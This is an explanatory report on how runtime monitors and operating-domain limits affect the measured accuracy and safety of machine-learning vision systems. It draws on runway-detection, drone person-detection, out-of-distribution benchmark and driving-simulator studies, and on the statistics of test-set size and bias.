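To see how the monitors handle poor images, Dario and colleagues made 15 altered copies of the test set by applying five distortions at three strengths each. The distortions were excess brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and Gaussian noise, which is random variation in pixel values. The domain monitor cannot detect such changes, so the researchers tested only the other two monitors.

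With the strongest noise, the detector alone is wrong on 81.6 percent of images. The distribution monitor reduces the undetected-error rate to zero by rejecting every image, including the 18.4 percent that the detector got right. This may well be the correct response to a broken camera, but the system gave no answers, so the zero rate does not measure its accuracy.

The distribution monitor had an undetected-error rate of zero in 6 of the 15 tests. It rejected every image in five of them. In the sixth, which used the weakest noise, it accepted about 0.2 percent of the images, or about four of 2,212.

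Less extreme distortions are more informative because the monitor accepts enough images to give a meaningful error rate. The last two columns are again derived.

| Distortion | Error rate with no monitor | Undetected-error rate with distribution monitor | Coverage (derived) | Accepted-input error rate (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest defocus blur | 24.6% | 17.3% | 66.0% | 26.2% |
| Medium fog | 26.1% | 6.2% | 21.4% | 29.0% |
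| Strongest fog | 29.3% | 1.2% | 5.3% | about 23% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 32.7% | 80.6% | 40.6% |

In medium fog, there is no sign that the monitor picked out the images on which the detector was failing. It rejected almost four in five images, which removed a similar share of the errors, about three-quarters. The detector was wrong on 29.0 percent of the images the monitor accepted, compared with 26.1 percent of the full set, a difference within the range of chance.

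In the strongest fog, the monitor rejects 94 percent of the images that the detector would have got right. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for abnormal images because abnormal conditions are relatively rare. This argument is good when the problem is a damaged sensor but weaker when it is fog, which can last for hours, so the system could be unavailable to every aircraft that lands during that time.

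The model-scope monitor fails in the opposite way. It was the best of the three on the normal images, but with the strongest noise it rejects only 13.2 percent of images, and the detector got most of those right. The error rate on the images it accepts is 88.6 percent, compared with 81.6 percent with no monitor (the 13.2 and 88.6 are derived). In 5 of the 15 tests, the images this monitor accepts have a higher error rate than the full set. Dario and colleagues attribute this weakness to the monitor's dependence on the detector, because noise that disturbs the detector also disturbs the values the monitor checks. The monitor works from detections, so it may also have had little to check when the detector found no runway.

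These results are consistent with *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, which tested monitors on standard image sets. It found that very good scores for spotting unusual inputs can give a false impression of safety and don't identify which monitor catches errors best. The distribution monitor would score perfectly at recognising images distorted by the strongest noise, but it was barely better than chance at catching the detector's 447 errors on the normal test set.

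### Finding people from a drone

The flight tests at Cochstedt produced a much larger difference. Torens and colleagues designed them to collect images inside and outside the person detector's domain, which covers heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds of up to 10 metres per second and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical.

The team made twelve flights along the same route in October 2022. According to the flight plan, six stayed within the detector's limits on height, speed and camera angle. The other six each broke at least one limit. One was at 80 metres and one at 10 metres, two had the camera tilted by 45 degrees, and two were at 15 metres per second, one of these also below the minimum height. The detector was YOLOv7-tiny, another small member of the YOLO family. It was trained on images from earlier test flights and from a public collection of aerial photographs made for search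 and rescue.

The drone carried two monitors. The domain monitor received position, speed and camera angle from a flight controller. It calculated height above ground by subtracting the mapped terrain height from the drone's measured altitude. The distribution monitor checked the same four image properties as in the runway study, whose method came from this project. A safety switch treated a detection as trustworthy only if both monitors accepted the image.

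The researchers randomly picked 587 of the 6,993 recorded images and labelled them by hand. They marked 684 people, all of them mannequins. A detection counted as correct if its overlap score was at least 0.5. *Precision* is the share of the detector's detections that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the labelled people it finds.

| | All labelled images | Images inside the domain |
|---|---|---|
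| Precision | 74% | 96% |
| Recall | 51% | 87% |
| False detections, as a share of all detections | 26% | 4% |
| People missed | 49% | 13% |

Missing a person is the detector's most serious error, because an automated landing could then go ahead with someone on the pad. After a false detection, the aircraft can wait, ask a pilot for help or land elsewhere. Torens and colleagues add that false detections can also become dangerous if the aircraft runs out of alternatives, or if an attacker causes them at several landing sites at once.

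In *Ensuring Safety of Machine Learning Components Using Operational Design Domain*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2023) also concluded that monitoring the domain can support both performance and safety. The 2025 paper extends that work, so the two are not independent evidence.

### How badly does the detector do outside its domain?

The flight-test paper compares in-domain images with all images, not with out-of-domain ones. The 51 percent recall on all images is a weighted average of recall inside and outside the domain, and recall inside was higher, so recall outside must be below 51 percent. The exact figure depends on how many of the 684 mannequins appear in in-domain images, which the paper doesn't report. If a third of them do, the detector found about 33 percent of the rest, or only about 15 percent if half do. The in-domain share cannot be much above 59 percent, because recall outside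 the domain would then be negative.

So the detector missed at least half the people outside its domain, and probably many more. The runway detector, by contrast, did nearly as well outside its domain as inside. The person detector's limits relate more directly to what the camera sees. Torens, Gupta and colleagues explain in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems* that the team recorded training data within these limits. With the camera pointing straight down, a person covers a quarter as many pixels from 80 metres as from 40 metres, and sixteen times as many from 10 metres as from 40 metres.

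The drone also went far outside the domain, with a height of 80 metres against a limit of 50 and a camera angle of 45 degrees against a limit of 10. Flights at 55 metres or 12 degrees would probably have shown a smaller drop in recall. The test therefore supports the general choice of parameters, but it doesn't show that 50 metres and 10 degrees are the right limits.

The overall gap also depends on the flight plan. Half the flights were designed to break a limit, which no operator would do in normal service. If recall outside the domain were 33 percent and only one person in ten appeared in an out-of-domain image, recall would be about 82 percent overall and 87 percent inside the domain, a gap of 5 points instead of 36. The 51 percent recall measured on these flights is therefore not an estimate of recall in normal service.

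### What the in-domain result covers

The test behind the in-domain figures of 96 and 87 percent covers only part of the domain. Five of the six flights planned inside the domain were at 40 metres, and the sixth was at 20 metres with a stretch at 30. All six were at 5 metres per second. No flight was planned for the top 10 metres of the height range or the faster half of the speed range. One of the six had no mannequins, and the team cut another short after two minutes because of a power problem. The paper doesn't report how many of the 587 labelled images were inside the domain, so readers can't work out coverage or how precise the in-domain figures are.

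On another of the six flights, the researchers put three layers of clear adhesive tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. They sorted the images by height, speed and camera angle, and these criteria alone would keep the blurred images inside the domain. But a chart in the paper compares the taped flight with "flights within ODD", which suggests they counted it as outside. If the in-domain recall of 87 percent includes the blurred images, the detector's recall on clear in-domain images may be higher.

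Blurred images in the tape were easy to identify by their edge scores. The highest score among them was 0.01, and the lowest among the other images was 0.1, so any threshold between those values would separate the two groups completely. Brightness, saturation and entropy were too similar across the groups to be useful. The researchers didn't report how well the detector performed on the blurred images, so it's unclear how many errors this check would prevent.

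The images were sorted after the flights, so the scores don't measure how well the monitors and the safety switch would have separated good images from bad ones in the air. The team also hadn't connected the monitors to the autopilot. The design makes a human pilot the fallback. A warning light comes on when the monitors are filtering images, and the pilot can always check the camera picture for people. The tests didn't measure how reliably pilots do this, so the system's failure rate is unknown.

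Precision and recall also measure detection of individual people in individual images, while the aircraft makes one decision per landing. The detector can process up to 15 images a second, and Torens and colleagues point out that a drone could hover for a few seconds and check the scene many times. If errors were independent, a detector that misses a person in 13 percent of images would miss that person twice in a row only 1.7 percent of the time. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because images taken a fraction of a second apart are almost the same, and a person who is hard to see in one will probably be hard to see in the next.

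The in-domain recall is the right figure if the aircraft decides to land while hovering between 20 and 50 metres, and if its camera and surroundings resemble those in the test. It doesn't cover the rest of the descent. If the aircraft descends at a steady speed from 50 metres to the ground, two-fifths of the images come from below 20 metres, where the safety switch would no longer accept the detector's output. The pilot would have to notice anyone who walked onto the pad during that time.

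## Can a monitor keep a system within the conditions where it is accurate?

A monitor can only partly keep a system within the conditions where it is accurate. A monitored system can still give a wrong answer because the monitor accepts an input from outside the operating domain, or because the model makes a mistake on an input from inside it. A better domain monitor reduces only the first kind of error.

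### What an imperfect monitor lets through

The earlier example with 100,000 inputs assumed a monitor that sorts every input correctly. Suppose instead that the monitor accepts 95 percent of the 90,000 in-domain inputs and 20 percent of the 10,000 out-of-domain inputs. The model's error rates are still 1 percent inside the domain and 30 percent outside.

| | Inputs | Accepted | Errors among accepted | Rejected | Right answers lost |
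|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain | 90,000 | 85,500 | 855 | 4,500 | 4,455 |
| Outside the domain | 10,000 | 2,000 | 600 | 8,000 | 5,600 |
| Total | 100,000 | 87,500 | 1,455 | 12,500 | 10,055 |

The error rate on accepted inputs is 1,455 ÷ 87,500, or 1.66 percent. Inputs from outside the domain make up only 2.3 percent of those the monitor accepts, but they cause 41 percent of the errors. An in-domain test would still give an error rate of 1.0 percent, about 40 percent below the rate for the inputs the system answers.

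The monitor is still useful. It removes 2,445 of the model's 3,900 errors, or 63 percent, by rejecting 12.5 percent of the inputs. If the fallback again fails on 5 percent of rejected inputs, the system failure rate is 2.1 percent, compared with 1.4 percent for the perfect monitor and 3.9 percent for the model alone. The monitor also rejects 10,055 correct answers, about four for each error it removes.

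This calculation assumes that, within each group, the monitor is equally likely to reject right and wrong answers. A real monitor may reject one kind more often than the other. The 2,000 outside inputs it accepts may be the ones most like the training data. If the model got only 10 percent of them wrong, the error rate on accepted inputs would be 1.2 percent. But if the monitor relies on the model's own confidence, it will let through the model's most confident mistakes. If 60 percent of the accepted outside inputs were wrong, the rate would be 2.3 percent. A tester therefore has to count the errors on accepted inputs, because the monitor's acceptance rates and the model's error rates aren't enough to calculate the result.

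### How well do monitors recognise unfamiliar inputs?

Most research on this question concerns the training distribution, not the operating domain. Researchers mix test images from that distribution with images from other sources and measure how well a detector tells the two apart.

Early results were poor. Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, tested three monitors on 79 data sets made from traffic signs and small photographs. One checked the model's inputs, another its internal values and the third its confidence. The data sets included images that were unfamiliar because of new classes, bad weather, sensor faults or deliberate attacks. The main score was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a monitor that is always right, 0 for one that guesses and −1 for one that is always wrong. Most scores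 in the paper's tables are between −0.25 and 0.25, and the researchers concluded that the monitors were no more accurate than a random one.

The one very good result came from the input monitor on traffic signs in heavy snow. It scored 0.81 because it flagged 71 percent of the images and raised no false alarms. On the same signs in heavy fog, it scored −0.28. All three monitors made the system worse on familiar traffic signs. The classifier scored 0.96 alone but between 0.50 and 0.64 with a monitor, because the monitors rejected many correct answers. Monitoring also took about 96 percent of the processing time.

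These results are now mainly of historical interest. The classifier was a LeNet, a small, old network with about 100,000 parameters. Ferreira and colleagues also had to choose a rejection threshold themselves for two of the monitors, and a bad threshold can make a useful score look random.

Newer studies use larger models and often avoid the threshold problem by setting the detector to accept a fixed share of familiar images, usually 95 percent, and reporting the share of unfamiliar images it also accepts. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Detectors that used the models' confidence or similar outputs accepted more than 60 percent of unfamiliar images on average. The monitor in the 100,000-input example accepts 20 percent of outside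 inputs. If it accepted 60 percent, its error rate on accepted inputs would be 2.9 percent, and outside inputs would cause about two-thirds of those errors.

The result depends heavily on which unfamiliar images the researchers choose. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) draws them from ImageNet's own validation set. With every model tested, all 21 detectors in that benchmark accepted at least 64.4 percent of them. The model that did best on other benchmarks accepted an average of 21.2 percent of the unfamiliar images in those benchmarks, close to the rate in the example, but 65.0 percent in this one.

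Older benchmarks can also make detectors look worse than they are. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* compares 11 older sets of unfamiliar images with cleaned versions of the same sets. Cleaning reduced the average share of images that the detectors accepted from 22.6 to 12.2 percent. Presumably some of the removed images showed familiar objects, so the detectors were right to accept them.

### Why are unfamiliar inputs hard to detect?

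A classifier learns only what it needs to tell its own classes apart. Li, Lu and colleagues trained one on aircraft, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, and its internal values for the two overlapped heavily. A detector that measured the distance from the internal values of familiar images had an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC here measures how well the detector ranks familiar images above unfamiliar ones, and guessing would give 0.5.

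Monitoring confidence has a different weakness, because confidence doesn't measure how familiar an image is. A model can be unsure how to label a familiar image, such as an ImageNet photograph that shows objects from two classes, and confident about an image unlike anything in its training data. In surgical images from *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical imaging, a classifier gave the label "grasper", a type of instrument, with an average confidence of 79 percent on familiar images and 94 percent on images from an unfamiliar set. Detectors that used the classifier's outputs had an average AUROC of 0.34 on that set, worse than guessing, and a monitor with a confidence threshold would have accepted the unfamiliar images more readily than the familiar ones.

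These problems shrink slowly as models get larger. Li, Lu and colleagues estimated the best result any detector could get from a model's internal values by training a simple linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real monitor couldn't be trained this way because its developers don't know what will turn up. Even with the largest model, trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC on the hardest set was more than 5 points below perfect. The researchers call this error irreducible, although a more complex classifier might extract more from the same values. Real detectors did considerably worse.

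Developers can also train a model to be unsure about a chosen set of outside images. In Li, Lu and colleagues' experiment, this helped the model detect most new classes but reduced its accuracy by more than 10 percent on altered images of classes it knew. Such training therefore makes the system less useful where people might prefer it to keep working, such as on images from a different hospital's scanner.

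### What would a perfect detector still miss?

A monitor that recognized every unfamiliar input would still let errors through. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* tested this on three familiar image sets, each paired with nine unfamiliar ones: three with new classes, three with altered brightness, blur or coarser pixels, and three with adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool the model. The researchers ran each of the 27 pairs with two types of network, for 54 tests in total. They knew which set each image came from, so they could simulate a detector that rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one, then count how many of the model's errors it caught.

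In the median test with new classes, the perfect detector caught less than 93 percent of the errors. It caught a smaller share in the tests with altered images and attacks. It missed only errors on familiar images, because a perfect detector has to accept those images.

The 7 percent figure can't be applied to a system in use, because the share of errors a detector misses grows as unfamiliar inputs become rarer. Suppose a model gets 5 percent of familiar images wrong and every image of a new class wrong, since it has no correct label to give. If the two kinds are equally common, a detector that perfectly identifies new-class images still misses 5 of every 105 errors, or about 5 percent. If only one image in 100 shows a new class, it misses 83 percent of the errors.

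A model can still classify an altered image correctly, but it cannot correctly label an image from a class it never learned. The ResNet-34 network in the study classified 93.7 percent of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 80.4 percent when the researchers doubled the brightness, 55.2 percent at three times the brightness and 37.9 percent at four times. A detector that rejects every photograph at double brightness discards about four correct answers for each error it prevents. There is also no obvious brightness at which a photograph becomes unfamiliar, so researchers who build a test have to choose one.

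For these reasons, detecting unfamiliar inputs is only a proxy for detecting errors. The proxy works if the model is right on nearly everything familiar and wrong on nearly everything else. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* recommends scoring monitors directly on the errors they catch, which needs no extra data because the test images already have labels. By that measure, Outside-the-Box was clearly the best of the six real monitors in the study, but it was not the best at spotting unfamiliar images.

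### Using two checks together

A monitor can check separately for unfamiliar inputs and for likely mistakes. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) gave each check its own threshold and accepted an answer only if it passed both. They tested this on familiar and unfamiliar images, and counted an accepted answer as an error if it was wrong or the image was unfamiliar.

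One evaluation of a model trained on ImageNet averaged the error rate on accepted inputs over every possible acceptance rate for familiar images. "Near" unfamiliar images resemble the known classes, while "far" ones are clearly different.

| | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence alone | 24.1% | 9.8% |
| Confidence plus the best detector of unfamiliar images | 22.6% | 7.7% |

The second check reduced the average by about a fifth on far images but only 6 percent on near ones. The two columns come from different mixes of images, so their overall levels aren't comparable. Used alone, none of the specialised scores beat plain confidence on near images, and only one did on far images.

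These figures are optimistic because, for each share of familiar images accepted, the researchers picked the pair of thresholds that worked best on the test data itself, so adding a second check could never make the result worse. In a smaller experiment, they fixed the thresholds beforehand, using unfamiliar images different from those in the test. The two checks together had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 26.0, compared with 24.4 for confidence alone. That advantage was about a third as large as when the thresholds were picked on the test data, where the scores were 31.9 and 27.2.

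Another approach, proposed in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), is to reject a prediction if the model's internal values lack the features that its final step relies on. This check could catch a normal-looking image that receives a confident answer even though the model has failed to extract the information needed for a correct one.

### Which errors do monitors catch?

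Monitors are most dependable when the domain's boundary is a physical limit. Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, note that simple sensor checks can detect when physical equipment has left its safe range, such as a range of temperatures. The Cochstedt drone's height and speed limits are of this kind. A monitor can enforce the height limit with a working altimeter, without interpreting images. But the runway test showed that such limits don't always mark where a model starts to fail. Ryan and McDermid give the example of an object detector that classified street art on a building as a bus. They also warn against assuming that fog and rain are as hard for a model as they are for people.

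Monitors also work well on images of entirely new classes, if they can recognise them, because rejecting such an image never discards a right answer. On other inputs, a monitor can discard many right answers. Averaged over the 54 tests in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, a simple version of Outside-the-Box caught 77 percent of the errors, but 32 percent of the answers it rejected were right. Errors would be much less common in normal service than in those tests, so a larger share of the rejected answers would be right.

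Monitors can also detect a lasting change much more reliably than a single odd input. *TERMon* (2026) describes a monitor for small devices that flagged 13.6 percent of unfamiliar images and 1.03 percent of familiar ones. The paper does not claim that the monitor can reliably detect individual unfamiliar images. But over 200 images, it would raise about 2 flags on average if the images were familiar and 27 if they were not. If the flags were independent, an alarm set to go off at 10 flags would almost always distinguish the two cases. Flags on successive video frames are not independent, so a real system would need a longer run of images.

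Sämann and Gross (2023), in *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving*, tested this idea on synthetic street scenes. They trained a model only on dawn scenes to label each part of an image. They then added a component that tries to rebuild the input image from the model's internal values. The reconstruction should be worse for images unlike the training data, so a poor one is a warning sign. For single images, the reconstruction scores for dawn scenes overlapped with those for night, fog, rain and other conditions. When they averaged the scores over 50 images, the overlap disappeared.

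At five images a second, those 50 images take 10 seconds. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 140 metres in that time. Sämann and Gross expect a higher frame rate to shorten the delay. The dawn test set had 1,775 images, enough for only about 35 separate runs of 50, so the perfect separation comes from a small sample. The result also doesn't show that a threshold chosen in advance would work as well.

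The model was much less accurate outside its training conditions, so this monitor would have removed many errors by detecting night-time images. But the reconstruction score alone did not predict the model's accuracy on an image, so it could not identify the night-time images that the model still got right. Among the unfamiliar images, accuracy even fell slightly as the reconstruction improved.

### Can a better model make its monitor worse?

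The share of errors that a monitor catches depends on which errors the model makes, so retraining the model can change that share. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) studied this in CARLA, a driving simulator. A neural network drove the car. A separate monitor, which used laser-scanner readings and no machine learning, braked hard if the car was about to hit something.

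The researchers saved the controller at five stages of its training, C1 to C5, and ran each version through 2,400 scenarios with four levels of traffic. They recorded every trip without the monitor, then replayed it and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before a crash to see whether this prevented the crash. They call the share of crashes prevented "coverage", which is unrelated to the share of inputs that a system accepts.

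C2 and C5 were the two safest controllers when driving alone. The table gives C2's figure first and C5's second.

| Traffic | Crashes per km, controller alone | Share of crashes prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
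| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

At every level of traffic, C5 was safer than C2 without the monitor but crashed more often than C2 with it. The difference was largest with twice the vehicles, where C5 had 26 percent fewer crashes than C2 without the monitor and 18 percent more with it. The monitor hadn't changed, and it still made every controller safer. The monitored car was also safer with C5 than with C1, the least trained version.

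For example, suppose a controller gets into 100 dangerous situations, and the monitor can prevent a crash in 80 of them. Further training removes 60 of those 80 but adds 4 that the monitor can't handle. The controller now gets into 44 dangerous situations instead of 100, but the monitor prevents a crash in only 20 of them, or 45 percent, down from 80 percent. The number of crashes rises from 20 to 24.

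Testing the controller and monitor separately can underestimate how often the car crashes. A developer could measure the monitor once, then multiply the share of crashes it fails to prevent by the crash rate of each new controller. Terrosi and colleagues point out that this needs much less testing than measuring the whole car's accident rate directly. But combining the monitor's results for C2 with C5's own crash rate gives an estimate of 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the four levels of traffic, which is 39 percent below the measured rate of 0.174. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to test the controller and monitor together after every change to the controller.

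The researchers present their numbers as proof that the effect exists, not as an estimate of how common it is. All five controllers were immature and crashed far more often than any car allowed on the road. The researchers trained only one series of controllers, so they couldn't tell how often further training would have this effect. The test also gave the monitor no chance to cause accidents, for instance by braking suddenly in front of another car. Including such accidents could make the monitored car look worse.

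The same reasoning applies to a monitor that accepts or rejects images. If retraining removes mainly the errors that the monitor used to catch, the undetected-error rate will fall less than the model's error rate. Ryan and McDermid add that retraining can change the conditions in which a model works, even though the written domain stays the same. A monitor that checks position or speed against the written limits would still accept the same inputs, including any on which the retrained model does worse.

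## Can the choice of domain and test data inflate the result?

An in-domain error rate can be too low even for inputs inside the domain. This happens when developers move the boundary to leave out failures they have already seen, or when the test data don't match the domain as written. An average over the whole domain can also hide a group of inputs on which the system does badly.

### Drawing the boundary after seeing the failures

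Suppose a detector has a true error rate of 10 percent in each of 20 conditions, such as combinations of weather, light and distance. A team that tests it on 50 images from each condition will count about 100 errors in the 1,000 images, but chance will spread them unevenly, so one condition might have two errors and another nine.

The team decides that the detector doesn't work well enough in the five conditions with the highest measured error rates and removes them from the domain. On average, those five account for about 38 of the errors. The other fifteen have about 62 errors in 750 images, so the measured error rate falls to about 8.2 percent. The domain is now a quarter smaller, but the detector hasn't changed, and it will still get 10 percent of images wrong in the remaining conditions.

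Removing ten conditions instead of five would bring the measured rate just below 7 percent. More data reduces the effect, so with 500 images of each condition, removing the worst five would give about 9.5 percent.

Real conditions differ in difficulty, and excluding the hard ones is often good engineering. But a team can't use the same results both to choose the boundary and to measure how well the system does inside it. The remedy is to fix the boundary and then test on fresh data. In the example, new images from the fifteen remaining conditions would give about 10 percent, showing the team that narrowing the domain had achieved nothing. If the team moves the boundary again, it needs another fresh test set.

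### How the runway domain changed

Developers also move domain boundaries for reasons unrelated to test results. The runway images in the earlier experiment come from a public data set presented in *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023). In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) describe how they narrowed its domain. They began with the landing cone. An object detector can't tell which of two parallel runways the aircraft should land on, so they required the aircraft to be in the cone of only one runway. Their image generator, Google Earth Studio, couldn't produce bad weather or realistic night scenes, so they restricted the domain to clear daylight.

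These changes make the domain resemble the available data more than the intended job, though they don't create the statistical bias in the example, because nobody made them in response to errors. According to *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), the first version of the data set covered only airports with a single runway, while airports with two or more handle 80 percent of commercial air traffic.

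The 2026 version covers airports with several runways and redefines the cone. It raises the roll limit from 10 degrees to 30 when the aircraft is more than 4.5 kilometres from the runway. It also reduces the permitted sideways angle from 4 degrees to 3. An image taken 5 kilometres from the runway at a roll of 20 degrees was outside the old domain but may be inside the new one. The same detector could therefore have different in-domain scores under the two versions.

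Bougacha and colleagues also label runways as in a margin around the domain if some parameter is beyond its normal limit but within twice that limit. They trained one detector to find only in-domain runways and another to find those in the margin as well. The table gives each detector's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall.

| Runways that count as correct targets | Trained on in-domain runways | Trained on in-domain and margin runways |
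|---|---|---|
| In-domain only | 0.697 | 0.627 |
| In-domain and all in the margin | 0.650 | 0.694 |
| In-domain and a selection from the margin, made after the results | 0.688 | 0.698 |

Which detector scores better depends on where the domain's boundary is drawn. The second detector found 7,808 of the 8,178 runways in the margin, but under the strict rule each of those detections counts as false.

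The score in the last row deliberately draws the boundary after the results are known. For each detector, it includes whichever margin runways give the highest score, so a runway the detector finds can count in its favour and one it misses can be left out. By definition this score can't be lower than the strict one, yet the first detector's is (0.688 against 0.697), so the calculation apparently didn't find the best selection. Bougacha and colleagues propose the score for comparing detectors that behave differently near the boundary, which is a reasonable use, but it would be a poor basis for a safety claim.

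### Test data that don't match the domain

Cappi and colleagues present the original data set as a worked example of data that comply with a written domain. But Dario and colleagues found that only 64 percent of its training images were inside the landing cone. They don't report which limits the rest broke. Part of the cause may be how the software combines rotations. Bougacha and colleagues explain that rolling and then pitching a simulated aircraft also changes its yaw, which can push an image over a limit. A test on data with this mix would not be an in-domain test, even if every step of the collection had aimed at the domain.

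Two requirements from the aviation guidelines help describe such mismatches. A data set is *complete* if it covers the domain according to stated criteria. It is *representative* if it covers the full range of every parameter and the values are distributed as the specification requires. Cappi and colleagues checked for representativeness by comparing the training images with the test images, assuming that the test images represented the domain faithfully. Close agreement between the two sets does not show that either resembles real landings. The researchers left the comparison of synthetic and real images to future work.

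Their check found that few of the images show a runway that looks large, as it does when the aircraft is close. Those images belong to the domain but barely affect the average score, so a detector could fail on many of them and still score well.

A mismatch between test data and real landings can also make a result too low. For the 2026 version, Bougacha and colleagues drew positions and angles uniformly from the permitted ranges, so a roll of 25 degrees far from the runway is as common in the test as level flight. Such a roll is presumably much rarer in real landings, so the test gives it too much weight.

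Quality control can inflate the result. The team started with the world's 300 busiest airports and kept 260, dropping those with poor satellite pictures. They also discarded images with badly degraded or missing runway markings. This is sensible when the image software caused the defect, but it might also remove runways whose paint is actually worn.

The source of the test images can also inflate the result. A runway detector trained only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane did well on X-Plane test images but poorly on images from the four other sources. A developer who tested it only on X-Plane images would have seen a good in-domain result that depended on how X-Plane draws runways.

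### What does a test without errors show?

Even a test set that matches the domain may contain few or no examples of a rare condition. If a condition within the domain occurs once in 10,000 inputs, a random test of 3,000 inputs has a 74 percent chance of not including it. A model that always fails in that condition makes at least one error per 10,000 inputs, which is ten times the limit for a system allowed only one per 100,000.

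The same arithmetic limits what a perfect score can show. If the true error rate is *p*, the probability of no errors in *n* independent inputs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest error rate that the test leaves open at 95 percent confidence:

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

So 3,000 inputs without an error still allow a true rate of about 0.1 percent. With one error, the limit rises to about 0.16 percent. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, list the failure rates that safety standards permit. The strictest level for equipment that works only on demand allows one failure in 10,000 uses, which would take 30,000 independent tests without a failure. Key aircraft components may fail once in a billion flight hours, and no one could run a test of three billion hours. (A later section applies similar arithmetic to driverless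 cars.)

Images of the same runway are not fully independent. Dario and colleagues put all images of a runway in the same set when they divided their data for training and validation, because such images are too similar to separate. The in-domain images they kept show only 27 runways, and the 2,212 test images show 79. For a detector that made no errors on those test images, the upper limit on the true error rate would be 0.14 percent if the images were independent. If the detector always got either all or none of a runway's images right, the test would amount to 79 trials, and the limit would be 3.7 percent. The correct limit is somewhere in between.

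### Can a test set ever be large enough?

Goldman and Tsotsos argue that for many uses of computer vision the answer is no. Their main concern is how people choose the images. In a random sample, the chance of picking an image has nothing to do with whether the model gets it right, and the estimate improves as the sample grows. Developers usually collect images from search engines or their own photographs, which may favour easy cases. The expected squared error of the measured accuracy is then approximately

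*ρ*² × (*N* − *n*) ÷ *n* × *σ*²

Here *N* is the number of images the model could be given, and *n* is the number tested. *ρ* is the correlation between whether an image is tested and whether the model gets it right. *σ*² is the variance of the model's correctness across all images, which is at most ¼. With a correlation of 0.1, testing half of all possible images gives an error of up to 5 percentage points, which is no better than testing a random sample of 100. If there are 10²⁰ possible images, half is 5 × 10¹⁹, far more than anyone will collect.

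The requirement for half of all images is too strong because it assumes that the correlation stays at 0.1 for smaller samples. But the paper also gives an upper limit on *ρ*², which is about *n* ÷ *N* for a small sample. For a million images out of 10²⁰, the correlation can't be more than one in ten million. The formula therefore doesn't show that an ordinary test set has a large error.

If images are collected in a biased way, collecting more of them the same way won't remove the bias, and the images alone can't show how large it is. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a non-random survey of 250,000 people that was only as accurate as a random sample of 10. They also cite image classifiers that did much worse on new test sets, even though the collectors had followed the original procedure.

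Goldman and Tsotsos acknowledge that random samples are sometimes available. A hospital can test software on every X-ray it took in a year. The result applies to that hospital as long as its X-rays don't change much from year to year, and to its neighbours only if theirs are similar. A narrow operating domain makes this kind of sampling easier, since developers can record inputs where the system will work.

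Developers can also correct for known imbalances by weighting each condition by how often it occurs in use, but Goldman and Tsotsos point out that weighting doesn't remove bias within a condition. The software behind *LARD 2.0* accepts recorded flight paths, so a test could reproduce the positions of real approaches. Realistic flight paths would not help, though, if the pictures of the ground were unrealistic.

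They limit their argument to uses where someone must show that a failure rate is below a threshold, and recommend examining how a model reaches its decisions instead of measuring that rate. But they accept that people disagree about what a reasonable decision process is, so it is hard to see how this could replace a measured failure rate.

### Averages that hide groups

A test can be large and representative and still give a misleading average. Goldman and Tsotsos give the example of a model with an error rate of about 1 percent in a population where 1 percent belong to a minority group. The model could be wrong about every member of that group and right about everyone else. The zero-failure limit is also much weaker for small groups. If 30 of 3,000 error-free inputs come from one group, that group's true error rate could still be almost 10 percent.

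Rejecting uncertain inputs can widen the accuracy gap between groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using five data sets on which models were known to rely on a feature that usually goes with the right answer but doesn't determine it. They grouped the data by answer and feature, then rejected more and more of the least confident predictions. Average accuracy rose on all five data sets, but the group with the lowest initial accuracy often didn't benefit.

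| Data set | Task | Misleading feature | Accuracy of the worst group as rejections increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour in photographs | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | Rises and falls |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung in X-rays | Tube or other support device | Rises and falls |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | Mention of Christianity | Rises and falls |
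| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | Rises slowly |

On MultiNLI, rejecting half of all inputs raised accuracy from 65 to 75 percent in the worst group and from 77 to 95 percent in the second-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 points. In the X-ray data, the worst group tended to be patients with fluid around the lung but no support device. The software matters most for these patients, because doctors may not have diagnosed or treated them yet.

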